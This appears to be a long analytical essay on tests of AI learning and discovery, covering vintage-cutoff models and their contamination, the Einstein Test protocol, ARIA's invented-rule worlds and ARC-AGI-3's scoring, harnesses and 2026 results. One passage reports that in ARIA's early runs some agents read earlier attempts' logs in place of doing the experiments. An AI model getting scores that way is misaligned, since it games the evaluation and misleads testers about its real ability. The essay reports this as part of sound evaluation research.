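Levine and colleagues' own vintage model is contaminated, although they describe such models as "contamination-free by construction". When they asked an early 7-billion-parameter version who was president of the United States in 1936, its answer named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed several of his New Deal laws. The full-size version can also give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. 张 (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a summary of a *Nature* feature, that the model can sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

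Such facts get in because the date on a document can be wrong or may not apply to all of its text. A library may have catalogued a book under the wrong year. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a 1925 book with a preface added in a 1960 edition. The talkie team used a program to find and remove documents containing phrases that revealed a later date, but it missed some.

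Researchers can check a cutoff by measuring how improbable a model finds descriptions of historical events. If *P* is the probability that the model assigns to a description, then

*surprisingness = −log₂ P / length in bytes*

A 100-byte description to which the model assigns a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰ would score 1.2. Levine and colleagues calculated this score for nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times*. Surprisingness rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, did a similar check with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The measure rose after the vintage models' cutoffs but stayed fairly flat for Llama 3.1, a modern model.

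These averages show that most later text is missing, but they can't rule out a stray page. How much such a page matters depends on the test. A preface that mentions the United Nations won't help a model write Python, but one paragraph of popular science could spoil a test of whether a model can discover general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity.

Modern influence can also enter when developers turn the model into a conversation partner. The talkie team had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the model's answers and trained the model to give higher-scoring ones. The average grade for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of five. The team then trained talkie on conversations between itself and Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, the smaller version wrote in "listicles", a style with little precedent in the etiquette manuals the team had used earlier in its training. A tester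 can avoid the problem by using the base model, which hasn't gone through this stage.

Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM, their own vintage model with a 1913 cutoff. They trained it on answers that used only words from a historical passage, plus a short list of grammatical words such as "the". Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first thousand of these answers, and people checked the questions for modern knowledge. Luo and colleagues then trained their vintage model to write questions for the rest. This should reduce leakage of modern phrasing, though a modern model still helped select the examples.

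### The Einstein Test

Python is useful for testing how a vintage model learns from examples, but many researchers want to know whether such a model could make a discovery by itself. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, suggested a test of this at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to 张, the idea is to train a language model on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it can discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes a version with a 1901 cutoff, where the model has to arrive at the results of Einstein's 1905 papers, including special relativity. According to *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026), Hassabis regards the test as a measure of AGI, which he expects within two to three years.

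The cutoff date changes how much the model has to discover. By 1911 Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time into a single geometry. A complete library from 1911 would therefore contain two of the main ideas behind general relativity, both of which are missing from the version with a 1901 cutoff.

A group of five academics published a more detailed protocol for the Einstein Test in May 2026. Developers first submit their system's design and training procedure. A committee of experts then chooses a historical breakthrough that the system hasn't encountered and collects the knowledge available before that breakthrough. The system can train on this collection and consult it during the test, but it has no other outside knowledge. The testers explain, in whatever format the system needs, which problems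 scientists of the time were trying to solve.

The system can also ask for experiments. The experts supply the results if scientists of the period had or could have obtained them. If the equipment of the time wasn't good enough, the system can propose its own approach, and the experts have to get the experiment done. The test ends when the system offers a solution or gives up. The system passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical discovery, or better. A system that passes could then receive all of today's knowledge and try to make a new breakthrough. The protocol doesn't specify how long a system should have or how many discoveries it must reproduce.

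Under the protocol, testers should not point out facts whose importance became clear only in hindsight, but its own example does this. In the example, testers challenge a system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks, as a way to special relativity. A few physicists before 1905 had equations that hinted at this effect, but nobody had observed it when Einstein's theory predicted it. A tester who asks for an explanation of time dilation has already told the system that time can run at different speeds, which was one of the hardest ideas to accept.

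### A model with nothing after 1900

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried something similar with a model called Machina Mirabilis. Hla trained it only on text from before 1900 and hoped it would produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. The prompts described observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Hla also gave the model the elevator thought experiment, in which a passenger in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration.

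张 reports that the model mostly failed. It wrote plausible physics prose that imitated its sources but did not connect the phenomena. Its best answer was that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea that light comes in small packets of energy.

That answer is less impressive than it sounds. Newton had proposed that light consists of particles about two centuries earlier, so the general idea was probably in the training text. Hla also knew the right theory and could recognize a promising remark among many bad ones, whereas a physicist in 1900 would have had no reason to pick it out. The model failed even with the elevator thought experiment, which was a larger hint because Einstein developed general relativity from the same idea.

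Hla's model was also very weak in general. Luo and colleagues tested it, under the name GPT-1900, on two sets of school science questions from the ARC benchmark (which is unrelated to ARC Prize) and on HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a passage. Guessing would give about 25% on each test.

| Model | Training text | Parameters | Easier science | Harder science | HellaSwag |
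|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | up to 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| talkie | up to 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | up to 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | up to 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

Some of the questions involve modern ideas, so the scores underestimate the vintage models. Even so, a model that does no better than guessing on harder school science questions was unlikely to discover relativity, so its failure is almost no evidence of what a stronger language model could do with the same texts.

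The obvious remedy is a larger vintage model, but old text is scarce and often badly transcribed. Levine and colleagues found that training on ordinary machine transcriptions gave only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription systems make fewer mistakes but sometimes insert modern facts, which is worse for this purpose. Language is also a limitation, because talkie's text is mostly English, while Einstein and many of the physicists he relied on published in German.

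The talkie team planned to release a model at about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's main model of 2020, in the summer of 2026. They also estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model similar to the original ChatGPT. In mid-September their website still described the larger model as a plan. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models represent the past, still used the 13-billion-parameter version that month. The chat version of talkie scored 22.6 on the benchmark's knowledge questions, compared with 94.4 for the modern model Kimi K3. Even the planned models would be far weaker than the systems that now prove open conjectures.

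### A test that almost everyone would fail

Thousands of physicists had access to the literature of 1911, but only one of them came up with general relativity, so a machine as capable as a typical good physicist would almost certainly fail Hassabis's test. Most definitions of AGI require much less. The "Competent" level of Morris and colleagues, for example, requires the performance of a median skilled adult.

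Bayes' rule shows how little a failure would tell a tester. Suppose a human-level general system would pass one time in a thousand, and a system that is strong only within its training distribution would never pass. Starting from even odds, the probability that the system is general after a failure is

*0.999 / (0.999 + 1) = 49.97%*

A failed test therefore couldn't settle whether Zahavy (2026) is right to argue in *LLMs can't jump* that language models can't make the leap from evidence to a new hypothesis.

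A pass would seem to settle the matter, but with such a hard test even a small risk of leakage becomes important. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the theory slipped into the training text, and that either system would pass if it had. The general system then passes with a probability of about 0.011 and the other with a probability of 0.010. After a pass, the probability that the system is general is only

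*0.011 / (0.011 + 0.010) = 52%*

The numbers are invented. A system much better than most physicists would pass more often, so a leak would be a less likely explanation for a pass. Still, nobody should accept a pass without an exhaustive search of the training data, preferably followed by passes on several other discoveries.

An easier set of discoveries would be more informative about human-level ability. Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, which Levine and colleagues mention as a possible target for talkie, is a good candidate because Alonzo Church reached its central result independently around the same time. They also mention patents for the helicopter and xerography, the process behind photocopiers. Testers could rank such discoveries by how many people made them independently and see how far up the list a model gets. They would still have to write the prompts without hints,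 perhaps by having someone who doesn't know the solution describe the problem from old sources.

### Worlds with invented laws

A simulated world lets testers use the newest models, because they don't need to remove anything from the training data. Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave an AI model of orbital mechanics several simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws, hoping it would find the law of gravity. According to 张, it learned something from the data but produced a different, wrong law for each system. These simulations used real physics, so a language model trained on textbooks could answer the same question from memory.

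ARIA, a British research funding agency, avoided this problem by making up the laws. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five virtual worlds that resemble chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and a system of causes and effects. Each has about five hidden rules, and experiments in it give completely different results from the same experiments on Earth. A model that relied on its memory of real chemistry would get the wrong answers. ARIA has kept the rules secret so they don't end up in training data.

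The agency built a harness called Albert, which uses a language model in several roles. The "Explorer" takes initial measurements with the world's three to six instruments. The "Theorist" then suggests several hypotheses and experiments to test them, the "Director" chooses one, and the "Technician" carries out the experiment. This cycle repeats for up to 24 hours, or until the Director decides that the theory is complete. When the notes get too long, a "Chronicler" condenses them.

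Each model had three runs in each world, and ARIA counted only the best run. GPT and Gemini models judged how many rules the submitted theory contained, and people checked many of the judgments. GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world and four in the causal world. Gemini 3.5 Flash found all five in the causal world but only two in chemistry. Neither model found more than three of the five in ecology, physics or genetics, so GPT-5.5 found at most about 18 of the 25 rules. These results are from June. Scores had improved considerably over the previous six months, and stronger models followed in the autumn.

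This is good evidence against the claim that language models can only repeat rules from their training data. GPT-5.5 could not have read the rules of the chemistry world in any document, and it found all of them by experiment. The scores are weaker evidence of how reliably a model can do this. A model that completely solves a world in a third of its runs has a 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, chance of doing so at least once in three runs. ARIA also doesn't subtract points for wrong rules, so a theory with five correct rules and ten false ones gets full marks, though it would be much less useful to a scientist.

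It is also unclear how far these worlds are from the training distribution, because the rules are new but may be of familiar types. For instance, a made-up rule that a reaction speeds up when the mixture is cooled contradicts ordinary chemistry, but a model can easily form the hypothesis by reversing the usual rule. ARIA leaves open whether models can invent new categories or only find new relations between existing ones. It also gives no scores for people, so readers cannot tell whether three rules out of five is a poor result.

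In ARIA's early runs, when logs of previous attempts were visible, some agents tried to read them instead of rediscovering the rules by experiment. ARIA considers this sensible, since a human researcher would also look at a predecessor's notes. But a high score might then reflect an earlier run's discoveries, so ARIA isolated the runs from each other and restricted what the agents could remember. Even when an invented world keeps the answers out of the training data, testers also have to make sure that agents can't find them during the test.

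ARIA examined the effect of the harness in a second experiment, where agents had to mix 40 imaginary compounds into the best possible material. The compounds interacted in unexpected ways, and agents lost points for every experiment they ran. In some runs the agents could write their own programs, or pass on general strategies, but not exact answers, from earlier attempts. By themselves, these tools helped surprisingly little over 50 runs per setup. Agents sometimes wrote useful programs for choosing experiments, but sometimes spent most of the run debugging one. Tools helped far more with the esoteric programming languages, perhaps because a program there could convert the task into a familiar one. A program can't do the same for an unknown material until the agent has learned how the compounds interact.

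ARIA also warns that if language models help design these worlds, the rules may favour the models that later have to find them. A model asked for strange laws of physics may suggest the kinds that another model would guess first. Testers could check this by having people write half of the worlds without AI help and comparing models' scores on the two halves.

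## Tests of learning in an unfamiliar environment

ARIA scored agents on how many rules they found in its five invented worlds, regardless of how many experiments they needed. François Chollet thinks the main thing to measure is how much experience a system needs, so ARC Prize's newest test, ARC-AGI-3, counts every move. When the test came out in March 2026, people could learn its games, while the best AI model scored half a percent. Six months later GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, and some of the best-known people in the industry said that AGI had arrived.

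### Chollet's measure of intelligence

In simplified form, the formula for intelligence in Chollet's 2019 paper is

*I = average over tasks of [ GD / (P + E) ]*

*GD* is generalization difficulty, the share of the solution that the training examples don't supply. *P* is priors, the relevant knowledge the system had before it began the task. *E* is experience, the relevant information it received while learning.

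Chollet defines all three by the lengths of computer programs. Let *H(S)* be the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough, and *H(S | X)* the length of what a programmer would still have to add if *X* were already available. If *F* is the shortest program that fits the training examples, then

*GD = H(S | F) / H(S)*

*P = [ H(S) − H(S | the system at the start) ] / H(S)*

*E* adds up how much each new piece of information shortens the part the system still lacks, again as a share of *H(S)*. The full formula also weights tasks by importance and averages over the possible courses of training.

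Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long, and the shortest program that fits the examples supplies 600 of them, so *GD* is 0.4. One system starts with *P* = 0.2 and needs *E* = 0.8, so it scores 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.40. A second system starts with the same *P* but needs the same information repeated many times to learn it, which raises its *E* to 3.8. It scores 0.4 / (0.2 + 3.8) = 0.10, although both systems end up equally skilled.

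Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. The ARC tests are designed to control them roughly. Their tasks require only "core knowledge", such as the idea that objects persist and can move or collide, which keeps *P* low. Each task provides very little to learn from, which keeps *E* low, and is meant to differ from all the others, which keeps *GD* high.

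Everything a language model learned in training counts towards *P*, because that learning came before the task. A model that has trained on thousands of similar puzzles therefore deserves less credit for solving another one. Testers can count a model's moves, but they can't see how much of the solution came from training.

### The coloured-grid puzzles

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet published with the 2019 paper, shows a few pairs of coloured grids of at most 30 by 30 cells. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the test-taker has to apply it to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations.

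ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* recounts that language models made almost no progress on ARC-AGI for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In the 2024 competition, the best entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a model's parameters during the test. OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, later scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles.

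ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format but combines several rules in each puzzle, and people need about five minutes to solve one. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning competition entry that year scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. In December, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% (ARC Prize, 2025). The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that by July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored above 90% on both puzzle tests. In the 2026 competition, which allowed entrants only modest hardware and no internet access, four teams finished above 85% and the winner scored 91.25% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

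ARC Prize attributes the rise to models learning to reason through a problem at the time of the test, and probably also to training that came to cover this kind of puzzle. The first reason has good support, since models that answered without reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. But a system doesn't need to be broad to score well on the puzzles. Faisal mentions a 2026 entry with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2. Claude Opus 4.5, which could also write software and summarize contracts, had scored only slightly higher a year earlier.

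### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can use some combination of five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. One game resembles a maze with guards and moving patrols. The picture changes only when the player acts, so fast reactions don't help. Each game has several levels, which start easy, and later levels combine everything the player has learned.

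ARC Prize hired game designers and set up a small studio to make the games. Under the rules described in *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers could not use letters, numbers, recognizable pictures such as keys, or conventions such as green for "go", and they could not make games that resembled existing video games. Random play should win a level less than once in 10,000 attempts, except in the introductory levels, which a lucky player may pass.

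The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This is a loose standard. If each game needs a 400-line solution, the check rejects the pair only when a joint program has 400 lines or fewer, which is no longer than the solution to a single game. Two games that shared three quarters of their logic would need a joint program of about 500 lines and would pass. The check can weed out near-copies, but it doesn't show that the games are very different, and it doesn't measure how much they resemble games that a developer might generate for training.

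The private games are harder than the public ones and use a wider range of mechanics. ARC Prize doesn't put results from the public games on its official leaderboard, and it released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves to show how little those results mean. ARC Prize (2026) reports that one prizewinner in its open competition found that results on the public games didn't reliably predict results on the hidden ones. GPT-5.6 scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on a private set.

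For the human comparison, ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two finished every level on their first encounter with it. A successful attempt typically took about eight minutes. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants for the data released on the final 135 games.

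### How the scoring works

The score compares the number of actions that an agent needed with the number that people needed. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the middle one as the human baseline, *h*. If the agent took *a* actions, then

*level score = [ min(1.15, h / a) ]²*

With a human baseline of 10 actions, the results are:

| Agent's actions | *h / a* | Level score |
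|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 1% |
| 50 | 0.20 | 4% |
| 20 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 12 | 0.83 | 69% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 100% |

The cap of 1.15 stops an agent from using a two-move trick to make up for poor results elsewhere. The text of *ARC-AGI-3* gives 115% as the highest possible level score, but its formula squares the capped value, which allows 132%. According to The Decoder, the cap was 100% at launch.

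Later levels count for more of a game's score. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15, the second for 2/15, and so on up to 5/15. An agent that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck receives (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40%. Playing those levels faster than people wouldn't raise its score, because a game's score can't exceed the total weight of the completed levels. The final result is the average score over all games.

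### Objections to the test

momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, complains that the scoring is close to a yes-or-no measure of whether an agent matches good human players. It makes human scores high by construction, punishes anything slightly below them, and gives almost no credit for doing better. ARC Prize defends the squaring by pointing out that an agent with twice the human number of actions would otherwise get 50%, which seems generous. The choice matters most for anyone who reads progress from the scores. An agent that went from ten times the human number of actions to twice that number would have eliminated eight ninths of its excess, but its score would rise only from 1% to 25%. The remaining ninth would bring the other 75 points. Steady improvement can therefore look like years of failure followed by a sudden breakthrough.

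The scoring also doesn't show how well a typical person does. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that humans score 100%, which means only that some people can finish every game. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed a level, so it leaves out everyone who failed, and half of those who finished took more actions. From the official logs, OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but the estimate isn't surprising, since someone who finishes every level with 1.5 times the baseline number of actions scores 44%.

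The action limit is harder to defend. Testing a frontier model can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so ARC Prize stops an agent that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this makes a negligible difference because such a slow agent would earn almost nothing for the level anyway. But a stopped agent also never gets to the later levels. Suppose an agent needs six times the human number of actions on level 2 because it is slow to grasp one mechanic, and would match the baseline on the other four levels. Without the limit it would get

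*(1 + 2 × 0.028 + 3 + 4 + 5) / 15 = 87%*

With the limit, the agent gets credit only for level 1, which is 1/15, or about 7%. Such an agent is plausible, because ARC Prize later observed that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's mechanics.

The third objection is that models played through a bare interface. ARC Prize gave them no tools and the same short prompt, which told each model that it was playing a game and should try to win. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, explains that the harness discarded GPT-5.6's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the thinking behind them. When the history grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. A full grid has 4,096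 cells, so at one character per cell the model could see at most 42 past grids.

OpenAI ran the games again with two settings it uses in its own products. One kept the model's private reasoning, and the other summarized old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, not far below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester, and the model wrote only a sixth as much text.

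This is a strong objection, because people who played the games could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. Chollet largely accepted it. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers general settings fair if every customer can use them, and distinguishes them from software built for the benchmark or with knowledge of its format. He thinks it is acceptable to use different settings for different companies, though this makes comparisons less equal, if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. It still believes that a future AGI should manage with the standard harness, where the model has to choose what to write down.

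### The harness experiment

Before launch, ARC Prize tested how much a harness, the software around a model, could raise the model's score. It hired researchers to build general-purpose harnesses using three public games, then tried the harnesses on the whole public set, which the researchers had not yet seen. A harness from a team at Duke University let the model write Python code to search its record of past moves. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the Duke harness and 97.1% with it. On the game BP35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

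The TR87 result shows that the model could read the grids and send its moves, so the format hadn't caused its failure there. ARC Prize also concluded that success with a specially engineered harness on known games doesn't carry over to unknown ones. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the paper lists the three games the researchers worked with as LS20, FT09 and VC33. By that list TR87 was new to them, and the harness still worked there, though The Decoder's report calls TR87 a known game. The two extreme cases show that a harness can help enormously in one game and be useless in another, but not how often either happens.

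Later harnesses did much better on the public games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write a program describing how the game works, test it against what they had observed, and use it to plan their moves. GPT-5.6 reached 95.35% this way, and a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 reached 98.98%, without any change to the models' parameters. These scores are somewhat inflated because Zeng and colleagues reran every game that had scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. NVIDIA (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30% to 100% inside its agent system, AVO.

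A harness can help a model without containing detailed instructions. Tufa Labs won the first interim prize in ARC Prize's open competition with a 27-billion-parameter model that played each game by writing and running Python. The team found that the model did better when they let it improvise than when they gave it hand-crafted tools.

### From half a percent to saturation

The table shows official scores on the private games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. The scores come from ARC Prize, including its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and from Alberto, The Decoder and Faisal.

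| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March | 0.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | spring | 0.43% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | by July | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
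| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

GPT-5.6 was the first of these models to finish a whole game in an official test. According to Alberto, ARC Prize's analysts found that it almost always worked out the main mechanics, which earlier models often failed to do. In one game it discovered that it could move a tile one step aside to let another pass. It usually lost later, when it had to combine several such discoveries into a long plan. Alberto concluded that better support for memory and planning might be enough to raise the score to 50%, and within weeks OpenAI's two settings had raised the model's score much of the way there.

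Astra's results in September depended even more on the harness. With the standard one, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With the harness that kept its reasoning and summarized long histories, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. With reasoning turned off, its score rose from 35.2% with the standard harness to 96.7% with the Provider Adapter. If that setting leaves no hidden reasoning to preserve, nearly all of this gain must have come from better handling of the game's history. In that case, poor memory probably contributed a good deal to the low scores of early 2026, as did poor understanding of new games.

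Even the 62.7% score was above OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average person on the public games, and the private games are harder. So with either harness, Astra probably did better than a typical person, though ARC Prize has not published an average human score on the same set.

With the adapter, at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, even when they could finish a game. Its analysts report that Astra tracked each game in its own compact notation, recording where objects were, which rules it had confirmed and what it still planned to do. In another test, where it could run code, it built a small program library for the maze game. It started with a route-finder, then added combat rules and a model of the patrols,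 and used another program to check its predictions against what happened.

Counting actions measures only one kind of efficiency. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize's human testers cost about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. *ARC-AGI-3* deliberately uses the number of actions as a stand-in for all the resources a learner might use, and acknowledges this. That choice fits Chollet's formula, which doesn't include computing power, but someone who wanted to know whether Astra could replace human testers would also consider the cost.

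Open models made progress too, under much tighter limits. Tufa Labs won the year's main competition on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, according to Faisal. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard using one graphics processor for nine hours. Its agents tried a few actions at a time and saved confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable code to files. Frieder did not train the model's parameters on the test games.

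### Whether AGI had arrived

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing for Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI and thought Astra might mark its arrival, but left users to judge. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed the 99.9% among the model's achievements, along with 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. A few days later, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI uses, posted that AGI had arrived.

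Neither man offered a definition with the announcement. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* describes Huang's post as more marketing than measurement. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions".

Marcus thought more highly of Astra than of the announcement. *On Progress Toward AGI*, a forum discussion started by gleem, includes his first reaction, which he called very tentative. He found Astra impressive and felt vindicated, because he had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and Astra now seemed to build them for itself. He said that success on ARC-AGI doesn't prove AGI, despite the name. His main question was how robust the ability is. He expected Astra to perform best in verifiable domains and to have many problems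 with open-ended tasks in the real world.

Marcus would rather judge AI by the ten tasks in a bet he made with the policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024. They include following the plot of an unfamiliar film, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Forrester objects that several of these go well beyond what AGI requires, and that independent critics keep raising the standard towards superintelligence. His objection is fair for the Nobel Prize task, which almost no human would pass, but not for the film task. Another task is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it. Astra's result comes close to that one, though ARC-AGI-3's games are far smaller than commercial ones.

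ARC Prize called Astra a major milestone and a sudden large step in what leading models can do, but did not call it AGI. When it launched the test, it had said that saturating it would not prove AGI. Before Astra, Lukas Donkers, the first game developer ARC Prize hired for the project, explained in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that a system that fails such easy games clearly isn't AGI, but one that passes may still lack other abilities. The games are small, their rules never change, and each has a definite way to win. Much of human life isn't like that; a new manager, for instance, has to learn what the job is while other people disagree about it.

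This position is sound and ARC Prize took it in advance, so the charge of moving the goalposts is wrong here. But ARC Prize had also encouraged people to read more into the test. When it released the human data, it wrote that AGI is here when a system can learn like a human, and called the data the "receipt" showing that AGI did not yet exist. Readers who took this literally could reasonably think that, as of September, the data no longer showed this.

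Chollet was surprised mainly by the speed. At launch he had guessed that a leading model would saturate the test in about a year, depending on how much developers explicitly targeted it. It took half that time, and he said the pace of progress would surprise many people. The meaning of Astra's score also depends on how much its developers targeted the test.

### Learning ability or practice

Astra may have become much better at learning unfamiliar things in general. It may also have trained on a very large number of similar games, so that little in the private ones was unfamiliar. Chollet's formula shows how much this matters. Suppose that *GD* is 0.4 for a game, and that a person starts with *P* = 0.4 and needs *E* = 1.2. The person scores 0.4 / 1.6 = 0.25. If Astra needs half the experience and starts with the same relevant knowledge, it scores

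*0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.40*

But if practice on similar games had raised its *P* to 0.95, it would score

*0.4 / (0.95 + 0.6) = 0.26*

These numbers are invented. Astra finishes the game in the same number of moves and gets the same result on ARC-AGI-3 in both cases, but it learns far better than the person in the first case and only slightly better in the second.

ARC Prize's report on Astra doesn't describe the training data, so the evidence is indirect. A leak of the games themselves can't explain the wider progress. The winner of the open competition scored 72.56% on games that are never sent to a commercial developer's servers, and all entries run without internet access.

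Training on similar games is harder to rule out. The earlier tests give reason for suspicion, since OpenAI trained o3 on ARC's public puzzles and Gemini 3 used ARC's colour code without prompting. Companies also have a motive to train on similar games, because they advertise their scores. Games suit the generate-and-train loop too, since a win can be detected automatically. Astra's superhuman efficiency doesn't count against this explanation, because the human players were beginners, and someone who had already played a thousand such games would also try the right things first.

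The loop of generating lookalike tasks and training on them would be harder with games than with coloured grids. ARC Prize's designers found that thinking up new games was often harder than programming them. A model that generates a hundred thousand games may mostly repeat the same few mechanics, and the public games show only part of what the private ones contain. Training on lookalikes would still help with skills that all the games require, such as finding out what the keys do, guessing what counts as a win and keeping notes.

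The harness results suggest that much of the ability existed before Astra. GPT-5.6 went from 13.3% to 95.35% on the public games when Zeng and colleagues gave it a harness that organized its work better. If secret practice for Astra were the whole explanation, an earlier model with unchanged parameters should not have come so close. This evidence is limited because the harness builders could study the public games, and GPT-5.6 may have had some relevant practice too. Still, the harness required the model to describe each new game as a program and revise that program after mistakes, and the model could do it.

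Results outside ARC-AGI-3 point to a wider improvement. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 beat a randomized daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training cutoff, although players had already written a great deal about the first *Slay the Spire*. Astra set records in computer use, software engineering and mathematics at the same time as it saturated ARC Prize's games. Training on coloured-grid games alone would not produce those records. But a company that trains on everything its customers and critics test could raise all these scores together, as Krakauer's strong common factor also illustrates.

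The evidence suggests a real and fairly broad gain in the ability to explore, form hypotheses and plan. Practice on similar games may also have contributed, but it is unclear how much. The evidence is strongest for small worlds with fixed rules and clear signs of success, where a model can write down its theory and check it. The results don't show how quickly Astra would learn a job whose feedback is slow or ambiguous.

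ARC Prize could reduce the uncertainty by letting a group of people practise on the 25 public games and then counting their actions on private ones. If practice halved the number of actions, Astra's advantage over beginners would be about the same as an experienced player's. Participants in the existing data tried about nine games per session, so comparing their first and last games may already hint at how quickly such practice improves play. A second experiment could present new games in a different format, such as text or sound, while requiring as much learning. If people handle the change easily, a model that had learned how to explore should perform almost as well as before, while one that had learned about ARC's grids should perform much worse.

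ARC Prize is working on a harder successor instead. According to Faisal, it plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027 and to target an "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas as well as the application of known ones. A machine's failure on the earlier tests was informative because ordinary people could do them. If ARC-AGI-4 requires inventions that most people could not produce, a failure will be as uninformative as a failure on the Einstein Test. To avoid this, ARC Prize would have to find forms of invention that are as easy for people as its games were.

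## Whether solving open problems shows general ability

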